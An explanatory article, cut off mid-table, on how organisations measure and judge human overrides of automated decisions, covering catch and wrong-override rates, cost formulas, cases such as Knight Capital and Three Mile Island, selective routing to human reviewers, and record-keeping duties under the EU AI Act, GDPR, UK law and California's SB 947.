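# Measuring and rewarding human overrides of automated decisions

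## What is a human override of an automated decision?

A human override occurs when a person reverses, changes or sets aside an individual decision produced by software. Banks, hospitals, courts, employers and welfare agencies use software to make or recommend decisions, and many of them authorize staff to overrule it. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. The usual reasoning is that software makes mistakes and a person reviewing the case will notice some of them. But a person can also reverse a correct decision, so the presence of a reviewer is not by itself evidence that outcomes improve.

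Suppose a woman applies for a credit card. The bank's scoring model puts her just below the cutoff, and the software refuses her. A loan officer opens the file, sees that her missed payments all date from one long illness and that her income has been steady since, and approves the card. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, has a name for this. In the OCC's *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook for bank examiners, an approval below the cutoff is a "low-side override", and a refusal above it is a "high-side override". Such decisions can bring in information that the model lacks. The OCC is wary of them all the same. Loans below the cutoff often perform worse than loans above it, and a large volume of overrides can weaken the scoring model or point to illegal discrimination. (The poorer performance is not proof of bad judgement,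 since these applicants looked riskier to begin with.)

The refusal in this case was an *automated decision*, meaning a decision or recommendation that comes from software and takes effect unless a person changes it. The loan officer was the *reviewer*, the person with authority to override or stop the system. Unlike an override, a *stop* halts the whole system or process, including decisions nobody disputed.

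### Advice, action and stops

Some software only advises, and some acts unless a person prevents it. Bank lending uses both kinds. In the OCC's *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management*, an automated approval process has four possible results: auto-approve, auto-decline, recommended approve and recommended decline. Most unsecured loans are approved or declined automatically, while recommendations generally go to a staff member. An automatic decline stands even if nobody reviews it, but a recommended decline should have no effect until someone signs off on it. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, gives the usual labels for the two arrangements: "human in the loop" when a person approves the output, and "human on the loop" when a person monitors the system and can intervene.

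In practice, an automated system's advice can become the decision. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, calls this "quasi-automation". In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool. In Spain, an external audit of VioGén, an algorithm for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases.

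Agreement that high does not prove that the officers had stopped thinking, because an officer who would have reached the same assessment alone has not relied on the software. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the same point about experiments, where researchers need a decision the person made without the software's influence before they can call agreement reliance. The EDPS nevertheless recommends that organisations presume a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on recommendations. This is sensible, because a recommendation that will in practice stand unless somebody objects is an automated decision, whatever the official procedure.

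*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between an override and a stop with a hospital that uses software to look for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist who spots a mistake overrides the software by correcting the report for that patient. A clinical lead who sees a pattern of mistakes stops the software by suspending it for the affected conditions, and reports the problem to the vendor. The radiologist has to be right about only one scan, while the clinical lead has to be right about how the software performs in general. Suspending the software also means losing its correct readings for those conditions.

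### Switching off a safeguard

Auditors use "override" in a different sense, and they treat it as a warning sign. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which publishes guidance on the checks a company runs on its own operations, distinguishes "management override" from "management intervention". Intervention means setting aside a prescribed policy for a legitimate reason, usually because an unusual transaction does not fit the rules. Override means setting one aside for personal gain or to make the company look better than it is. The motives COSO lists include meeting unrealistic budgets and raising a company's market value before a sale.

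When a loan officer approves one refused applicant in her own name and records a reason, COSO would call it intervention. By contrast, a sales manager might turn off the fraud check for the last week of the quarter. Every application that week would go through a weaker process, but no individual decision would look reversed afterwards. COSO distinguishes the two by purpose, which is hard to infer from a list of cases. A long run of approvals just below the cutoff may reflect a loan officer's good judgment, or a manager lowering the cutoff without asking anyone.

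### The four outcomes

An automated decision is right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or overrides it. Suppose a lender's software makes 10,000 decisions a month, and 200 of them are wrong. A reviewer checks all 10,000 and overrides 150 of the wrong decisions and 98 of the correct ones.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 9,702 | 98 | 9,800 |
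| System wrong | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 9,752 | 248 | 10,000 |

Three rates describe this month:

- The *system error rate* (p) is the share of automated decisions that are wrong before any review. Here it is 200 out of 10,000, or 2%.
- The *catch rate* (h) is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer overrides. Here it is 150 out of 200, or 75%.
- The *wrong-override rate* (f) is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overrides. Here it is 98 out of 9,800, or 1%.

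Together they give the *override rate*, the share of all decisions that the reviewer overrides, rightly or wrongly:

override rate = p × h + (1 − p) × f = 0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.48%

That figure is easy to collect but also easy to misread, and so are the other rates if their denominators are overlooked. A wrong-override rate of 1% means that people overrode 1% of the correct decisions. Because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, these wrong overrides make up 98 of the 248 overrides, or about two in five.

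The catch rate and the wrong-override rate correspond to the "hit rate" and "false-alarm rate" of signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a real signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. Neither rate means much without the other, because a reviewer could catch every error by overriding everything, which would reverse 9,800 correct decisions, or avoid every wrong override by accepting everything, which would catch no errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) similarly recommends that examiners testing people who work with AI should measure both how well they catch errors and how well they leave correct output alone.

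By the same counts, a one-day stop delays 49 correct decisions for every wrong one if the errors are spread evenly through the month. A stop makes more sense when errors are clustered, for example after a faulty update.

The example also assumes that someone knows which 200 decisions were wrong, but lenders often do not. When a bank refuses an applicant who would have repaid, there is no loan and so no repayment to observe. What would have happened had the decision gone the other way is called the *unobserved alternative*, and not knowing it makes overrides much harder to judge than they appear in the table.

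### Why reviewers accept wrong decisions

The reviewer in the example let 50 wrong decisions through. Some may have been errors that nobody could have found in the file. The reviewer might have caught others if the software's answer had not already been on the screen. Accepting those is *overreliance*, which means accepting the system's output where one's own judgement would have done better. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it more loosely as accepting incorrect advice, which would include all 50. The looser definition makes counting easier, but it includes errors that the reviewer would have made alone. The opposite fault is under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice, which covers the 98 wrong overrides.

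One cause of overreliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The radiologists' accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, even among those with more experience. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) adds that the bias is especially likely when a system works well, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing goes wrong for some time, this habit can become what human-factors researchers call "learned carelessness". The reviewer in the example is in this position, because the software is right 98 times in 100.

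*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports more recent results for 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model was right on 46 and wrong on 76. When people saw the model's top two answers, their accuracy rose well above its unaided level on the 46 questions but did not meaningfully improve on the 76. People who saw the model's answers adopted incorrect ones more often than not. The lack of improvement is weaker evidence of overreliance than the fall in the mammogram study, and questions chosen for the model's low confidence do not fairly represent ordinary work. However, the difference in gains did not appear when people worked on smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers, which suggests that seeing the answers was part of the problem, in addition to the difficulty of the questions.

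### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues view the main purpose of human oversight as reducing risk. They argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if they have enough knowledge of the situation ("epistemic access"), the power to change the outcome ("causal power"), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS has collected cases that show how each condition can fail.

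Epistemic access means knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which interventions would help. In the Basque Country, police and judges use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner. They reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores, and sometimes followed them uncritically. Time matters too. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

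A reviewer with causal power can change the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues contrast this with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Organisational conditions can also make an option ineffective. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had formal authority to override the result, but they had excessive workloads and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

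Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching television on her phone. The official investigation found that her distraction kept her from acting in time, and that Uber's design had not done enough to keep her attentive. Sterz and colleagues use a similar example, a job overseeing autonomous vehicles that is so dull that a normal person cannot help losing focus. They argue that oversight fails there too, even if the person is conscientious.

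Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019) was a failure of intentions. Its software compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, and the EDPS judges that they had the power and understanding to override them, at least in theory. But performance targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review, which did not require any ill will towards claimants. Sterz and colleagues suspect that record-keeping can also distort intentions. They think a reviewer who must file a report after every override may let a decision stand because the objection is hard to explain.

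Sterz and colleagues also require knowledge, power and self-control for moral responsibility, which affects whom an organisation should blame. By this standard, a Polish adviser whose manager had forbidden overrides was not responsible for the wrong classifications that went through. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" where people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means. Punishing such a reviewer for missed errors would not fix the cause of the errors.

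The conditions are deliberately vague about how much knowledge or power is enough, since a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different amounts. They help an organisation find out why a reviewer is failing, but they do not provide a numerical measure of effectiveness. Gaube and colleagues instead judge effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. By that standard, a well-informed, attentive and well-meaning reviewer can still be ineffective if they catch too few errors to make up for the correct decisions they reverse.

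## When does human intervention reduce risk?

A reviewer reduces risk when the losses they prevent outweigh the losses they cause and the cost of their time. For each automated decision,

net value of review = p × h × L − (1 − p) × f × K − c

Here L is the loss from a wrong decision that nobody catches, K is the loss from a wrong override, and c is the cost of reviewing one decision. The reviewer prevents losses of p × h × L by catching errors and causes losses of (1 − p) × f × K by reversing correct decisions.

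The lender's reviewer catches 75% of errors and overrides 1% of correct decisions, and the software is wrong 2% of the time. Suppose that either kind of mistake costs £1,000 and each review costs £2:

0.02 × 0.75 × £1,000 − 0.98 × 0.01 × £1,000 − £2 = £15 − £9.80 − £2 = £3.20

Across 10,000 decisions a month, human review saves a net £32,000. The margin is thin because the reviewer prevents £150,000 of losses, but wrong overrides and review costs offset £118,000 of that.

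If the software improves, the same reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to reverse. Setting the net value to zero gives the system error rate at which the reviewer breaks even:

p = (f × K + c) ÷ (h × L + f × K) = £12 ÷ £760, or about 1.6%

Below that rate the lender would lose less money by accepting every decision unread.

| System error rate | Net value of review, per decision | Loss without review | Loss with review, including its cost |
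|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −£8.20 | £5.00 | £13.20 |
| 1% | −£4.40 | £10.00 | £14.40 |
| 2% | £3.20 | £20.00 | £16.80 |
| 10% | £64.00 | £100.00 | £36.00 |

Cheaper review would not lower the break-even rate much. Even if review were free, the rate would still be 1.3%, because most of the cost comes from wrong overrides. A reviewer who caught every error would lower it to 1.2%, and one who made half as many wrong overrides would lower it to 0.9%.

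The stakes matter more. If an uncaught error costs £5,000 and a wrong override still costs £1,000, review pays for itself at any error rate above about 0.3%. A hospital may reasonably have people check very accurate software if a missed brain bleed is far worse than an unnecessary second scan.

This assumes that h and f stay fixed as p changes, which is doubtful. Reviewers tend to try less hard when errors are rare, and the errors that remain after an improvement may be the hardest to see. If the catch rate fell to 50%, the break-even rate would rise to about 2.4%, and the reviewer would lose the lender money at 2%. A reviewer who came to trust the software might also reverse fewer correct decisions, which would lower the break-even rate.

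### What the average leaves out

The £1,000 is an average, so the reviewer's effect on losses also depends on which errors they catch. Suppose that 190 of the month's 200 errors cost £500 each and the other ten cost £10,500 each. The average is still £1,000. With the same 75% catch rate, a reviewer who catches 150 of the small errors and none of the large ones loses the lender £43,000 over the month, while one who catches all ten large errors and 140 small ones gains it £57,000.

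The formula also treats errors as separate events, but software errors tend to repeat. If a faulty update makes the software misread one kind of payslip, every applicant with that kind of payslip is wrongly refused. A reviewer who notices the pattern after ten cases and stops the process may prevent 2,000 more wrong refusals. At £1,000 each, preventing them is worth £2 million, far more than the value of the ten overrides.

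Whether to stop an automated process depends on the chance q that the system is faulty, the loss S that a stop would prevent, and the cost C of a needless stop. Stopping is worthwhile when q × S > (1 − q) × C, or equivalently when q > C ÷ (S + C). If S is £2 million and a needless one-day halt costs £20,000, a 1% chance of a fault is enough to justify the halt. But S shrinks with every hour that the process keeps running, so waiting for proof can lose most of the benefit.

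### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 a software fault at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, cost the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission regulates US securities markets, and the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the episode in detail. (Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.)

The fault was in an order router, the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the exchanges. A technician had installed new code on seven of its eight servers and missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That morning's orders activated the old code. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that stopped this code when an order was complete, so the server kept buying and selling. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

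The trades came at nearly 1,500 a second, far too many for anyone to review one by one. The useful intervention was to stop the trading. The loss averaged more than $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes.

Knight's staff had several chances to act sooner. Before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of them 97 e-mails that named the old code, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit, raised no automatic alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance for its technologists on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

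Staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there too and made the problem worse.

The Knight case is good evidence that stopping early helps, but weaker evidence for relying on people to do it. The SEC faulted the firm for lacking automatic controls that would block orders once it exceeded a preset limit. Such a control would have acted faster than anyone watching a screen. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

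The case also shows how hard it is to choose a value for L. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes. An estimate based on that incident would have been about one-sixtieth of the August loss. A needless stop would also have had a cost, since the router usually handled 1% or more of all trading in listed US shares.

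### Three Mile Island

Operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, turned a minor fault into a partial meltdown by intervening. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports that on 28 March 1979 the pumps supplying water to the steam generators failed, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it as steam, while the control room instruments indicated that the valve was closed.

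Emergency pumps had started automatically and were sending about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor's cooling system. No instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. The operators judged this by the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure, and that level was high and rising. They had learned in training never to let the tank fill completely, so they cut the emergency flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The core overheated and partly melted. The small release of radiation had no detectable health effects, but the reactor never ran again.

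In the formula's terms, this was a wrong override with an enormous K. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the accident would have been "relatively insignificant" if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause and pointed to the factors that had confused the operators. That seems right, because they had the power to intervene and were trying to protect the plant, but lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. A more diligent crew with the same training and instruments might well have done the same. The operators also ended the leak, more than two hours after it began, by closing a backup valve.

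The two accidents suggest asking what state an intervention leaves the system in, rather than generally preferring people or automation. Disconnecting Knight's router would have left the firm unable to send orders through it, a costly but stable state. Cutting the emergency cooling removed a protection when nobody knew whether the reactor needed it. An organisation can sensibly let staff stop a process on slight suspicion but require much stronger evidence before they switch off a safeguard.

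### Green's case against oversight policies

Governments often treat an algorithm as acceptable if a human reviews its decisions. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents that call for such review and argued that they assume reviewers have abilities that most people lack.

Many of the policies ask for "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that reviewers can overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and avoid relying on it too heavily. Green found little evidence that these conditions produce better decisions. Reviewers who can overrule an algorithm typically do so in the wrong cases. (A later section covers how anyone can know this about real decisions.) Explanations can make people trust an algorithm more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions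 to check. There are exceptions, such as the staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of the errors made by a screening tool for child-welfare cases.

Green's other objection would matter even if reviewers were better at the job. A promise of human review can make a poor system look safe enough to adopt, and it moves the blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

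*State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case, illustrates a contradiction in the policies. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green argues that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that cannot change any is useless.

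Evidence that people override badly does not by itself show that review does harm. Leaving aside the time and money review takes, its net effect depends on the number of right and wrong overrides, weighted by L and K respectively. If an uncaught error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, a reviewer can be wrong in ten out of every eleven overrides and still break even. This argument works when a wrong override leads to an unnecessary second scan. It is much weaker when a judge overrides a recommendation to release a defendant before trial, because a wrong override puts someone in jail.

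Green would keep people involved, but would require an agency first to justify using an algorithm at all and to show by experiment that its staff can oversee it. The experiments would start with laypeople in a laboratory and move on to the staff themselves. The public would then review the agency's case before the algorithm went into use. Green accepts that better design may help, for example by having reviewers record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's answer, but doubts that it can solve the whole problem, because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff and then ask the same staff to find the algorithms' mistakes.

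### Sending only some cases to people

That last argument is less decisive than it looks, because a person who is less accurate than the software overall may still be more accurate in some cases. An organisation can try to find those cases and limit human intervention to them.

Suppose the lender's software marks 1,000 of its 10,000 decisions as uncertain, and these contain 120 of the 200 errors, an error rate of 12%. If h, f and c stay the same, reviewing these decisions is worth £79,200 a month. The other 9,000 have an error rate of about 0.9%, which is below break-even, so reviewing them loses £47,200 a month. Reviewing all 10,000 decisions is therefore worth less than half as much as reviewing only the uncertain ones.

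Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a method for choosing which cases to send to a person and tested it on fact-checking. An AI model gives each statement a probability x of being true. The probabilities have to be calibrated, so that about 70% of the statements rated 0.7 are true. A designer who follows the model will then be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. A statement should go to a person when V(x), the probability that the person classifies it correctly after seeing x, is higher than that.

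V is called a "sufficient statistic" because a designer who knows it, and knows how often each value of x occurs, needs no theory of why people make mistakes or how hard they try. This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. For example, someone who sees 0.7 must be equally accurate whether the model rated every such statement at 0.7 or rated half of them at 0.5 and half at 0.9.

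To estimate V, the researchers paid 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each, with ratings from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. When the model was completely unsure (x = 0.5), people were right 62% of the time, against 50% for the model. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better by copying the model. A second experiment, with new participants, compared several ways of dividing the work:

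| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide every case without seeing the AI's rating | 68.9% |
| People decide every case and see the rating | 72.3% |
| The AI decides every case | 73.3% |
| The AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its rating | 74.7% |
| The AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its rating | 74.9% |

These results support part of Green's case and count against another part. When people had the final say on everything, they did slightly worse than the AI alone, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. But they improved the result when they decided only the uncertain cases. Showing them the rating on these cases made no significant difference. Sending people only these cases also cut the average time they spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20.

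The method predicted the accuracy of every arrangement to within two percentage points. It was most clearly wrong about people working without the AI, who did somewhat better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the model were also a little easier for them.

The benefit of routing shrinks as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues combined their estimate of V with ratings from GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026 that could search the web. They predicted an accuracy of 86.4% for full automation, 83.0% if people decided every case with the AI's advice, and 86.7% with selective routing. Under selective routing, people would still decide 13.9% of the cases, but they would be only slightly more accurate than the model on most of them. The researchers projected these figures from the 2024 participants and did not run a new experiment with the stronger model. When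 they checked 20 of the newer model's apparent errors, the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12, so a difference of 0.3 percentage points is weak evidence that selective routing is more accurate than full automation.

Fact-checking by paid amateurs is also very different from medicine or sentencing. The experiment counted every mistake equally, whereas a hospital would want a doctor to check even a fairly confident reading if a miss could be fatal. Routing by confidence also means that nobody sees the errors the system makes confidently. In the lender's example, 80 errors go through unread, and some of them could be expensive. An organisation that routes cases this way still needs to check a sample of the confident decisions and give someone the authority to stop the system. Routing also doesn't resolve Green's objection to systems that an agency should not be using at all.

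### Systems that need too much correction

According to the formula, review is worth more when the software makes more errors. At a system error rate of 10%, the lender's reviewer is worth £64 per decision, 20 times as much as at 2%. But even with review, the lender loses £36 per decision at the 10% rate, compared with £16.80 at 2%. The formula compares the same system with and without review, so a large benefit from review can mean that the lender should not be using the software.

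In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, the EDPS says that a system's need for frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm is a sign of deficient design. It advises organisations not to deploy such a system until they have dealt with the risks. Green likewise argues that an agency whose algorithm needs a significant number of overrides should improve it or stop using it. The EDPS still wants operators to have the authority to halt an entire system, without fear of reprisal, when they suspect a systemic fault.

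The checklist gives no figure for "frequent", and a count of interventions would be a poor test. Reviewers may be reversing a good system's correct decisions, in which case the review is at fault. A system may also be designed to hand over difficult cases. In the projections based on GPT-4o, the best arrangement sent 45.5% of statements to people, because the model's confidence was often low and people did better on those statements. The test should be whether a wrong decision takes effect if the person does nothing. A lender relies on people much more safely if its software holds an uncertain application until an officer decides it than if the software refuses the applicant and an officer has to notice the mistake.

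## What must organisations record about overrides?

Several laws require organisations to let a person overrule their software, but few require them to record what that person does. A company could comply with all four laws in the table below without knowing how often its staff override a decision. (The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, is the EU's main privacy law, and the UK has its own version.)

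| Law | Duty to have a reviewer | Duty to record or measure overrides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Systems must log events, but the Act does not name overrides among them | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The person affected can usually demand one | None stated | May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The person affected can usually demand one | None stated | February 2026 |
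| California's SB 947 | Yes, if an employer relies mainly on software to discipline or dismiss someone | None, but the employer must tell the worker that a person corroborated the output | 1 July 2027 |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules on human oversight do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act to postpone them. The amendment entered into force six days before that date, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Under the adopted text (Council of the EU, 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The reasons given in the text are late technical standards and delays in setting up national regulators.

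Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a bank could run an old scoring model for years without coming under the rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that reviewers can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can halt the system "in a safe state". Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the regulator.

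Article 12 separately requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, including events that help the deployer monitor how the system is working. The article does not mention overrides, though a regulator could reasonably argue that they are such events. The loan officer may also enter her override in the bank's own case-handling software, where the AI system's log would not capture it.

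The Act sets more specific logging rules for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The logs must identify the people who verified the results, and at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border agencies are exempt from the two-person rule where it is legally considered disproportionate. But the required log entries do not include the number of matches the verifiers rejected.

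Deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is too short for lending, because a borrower may default a year or two after the override. The Act also requires providers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is, but does not require anyone to measure the reviewer's accuracy.

### Data protection law in the EU and the UK

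Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions exist for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

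*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, points out that human review has two roles in the law on automated decisions. It is a safeguard after an automated decision, and it also determines whether the decision was "solely automated". The second role gives organisations a reason to add a token reviewer, because Article 22 does not cover decisions that a person has genuinely made.

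Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention override records, but the regulation requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply. An organisation that says its staff make the decisions will struggle to show this without evidence of what they did. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A lender that denies relying on the score this heavily would want to show how often its staff departed from it, and why.

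The UK replaced its Article 22 in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Organisations can make such decisions more freely than before if they inform the people affected and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. For employers who recruit with software, the legal publisher Chambers interprets the test as requiring a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. By that test, an officer who can only hear complaints about refusals already sent is not meaningfully involved in the original decisions.

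In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended an AI Bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not meaningful involvement, and that reviewers should be informed and independent enough to reach their own conclusion. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on it in the time available. These recommendations do not change the law. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government's deadline to respond passed without any commitments.

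### California's SB 947

The committee also heard that employers use AI to flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. California's governor signed a law on this problem, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must have a person corroborate the decision, using the underlying data or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If that person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

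The worker must then receive a written notice that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person reviewed and corroborated its output. No notice is due when the reviewer rejects the output and the worker keeps their job. The compulsory records therefore cover only cases in which the reviewer agreed with the software, so nobody could calculate an override rate from them.

Employers still have a reason to keep fuller records. Once someone shows in a legal case that an automated system contributed to a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty of $500 per violation may not deter a large company, but a court can also award damages and legal costs.

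### The EDPS checklist

The EDPS's May 2026 checklist on human intervention is much closer to a plan for measuring oversight. It is a non-binding self-assessment tool for EU institutions, and the EDPS did not design it to test legal compliance. The law firm DLA Piper considers it useful for companies as well.

The EDPS suggests that organisations define performance indicators for oversight, review them periodically and report them to management. Its two examples are the error detection rate, which corresponds to the catch rate, and the frequency of overrides. Neither measures how many correct decisions the reviewer reverses, so organisations that adopt them should add the wrong-override rate.

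Organisations should record and analyse every override. Override records alone will not give them the error detection rate, because the errors a reviewer missed are among the decisions the reviewer accepted. The checklist therefore includes regular audits of a sample of decision logs, for example 10% of the total, covering both favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

A sample of that size gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. The lender's reviewer accepted 9,752 decisions last month, and 50 of them were wrong. Auditors who check a tenth of the accepted decisions should find about five errors. By the usual 95% standard, finding five is consistent with anything from about 16 to 117 missed errors in the month, which means a catch rate between 56% and 90%. If nothing else changed, a year of such samples would narrow that range to between 70% and 80%. These ranges also depend on the auditors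 recognising every error they see, which is optimistic.

The checklist also includes a maximum workload for each shift, with no other tasks during review. One full-time reviewer working 160 hours a month would have 58 seconds for each of the lender's 10,000 monthly decisions. If a proper check takes three minutes, the lender needs 500 hours of review a month, or just over three full-time reviewers.

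The EDPS wants more than one person to independently review any decision that seriously affects someone, and wants organisations to document how often the reviewers agree. The rate of agreement is one of the few measures that can be calculated without knowing the right answer, although two reviewers can make the same mistake. The checklist also covers periodic tests of how well staff decide without the software, planted errors, and authority to stop the system without reprisal. Later sections examine the last two.

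### How banks record overrides

Consumer lenders have kept override records for decades, and their practice is more developed than anything in the four laws above. They count approvals below the cutoff (low-side overrides) separately from refusals above it (high-side overrides), because a low-side override may lead to a bad loan, while a high-side override may turn away a good customer. If the lender's 248 overrides consisted of 100 approvals and 148 refusals, the total alone would not show that its staff were stricter than the software.

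Staff also give each override a reason code, and the lender tracks which of these loans default. Suppose the lender makes 1,200 low-side loans in a year. Staff approved 600 because the applicant's missed payments had a temporary cause that had ended, and 600 because the applicant was a long-standing customer. In the first group, 24 borrowers (4%) default, and in the second, 84 (14%) do. If 6% of loans just above the cutoff default, the first reason seems to identify good borrowers whom the model underrates. The second does not, so the lender should probably stop accepting it.

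The comparison with loans just above the cutoff is important because the lender's average borrower had a much better score than the low-side borrowers. The low-side loans' overall default rate of 9% therefore looks poor next to the average. Reason codes are less useful if staff can choose "other", because many of them will, and the lender won't learn why they overrode the decision in those cases.

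Under Article 172 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold have to document each override of a borrower's risk rating and who was responsible for it. They must also analyse how the overridden loans perform, including the results for each responsible person. This duty covers internal ratings, not lending decisions, but it shows that regulators can require organisations to measure overrides as well as permit them.

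Lenders can track defaults only on loans they approved, because refused applicants have no repayments to observe. They can count their high-side overrides, in which staff refuse applicants the score would have approved, and compare the reasons for them. Judging whether those overrides were correct requires the methods in a later section.

### A model log entry

The same approach can work outside banking if the log contains the right fields. The entry below is for the woman whose credit card application the software refused and the loan officer approved.

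| Field | Example | What it later makes measurable |
|---|---|---|
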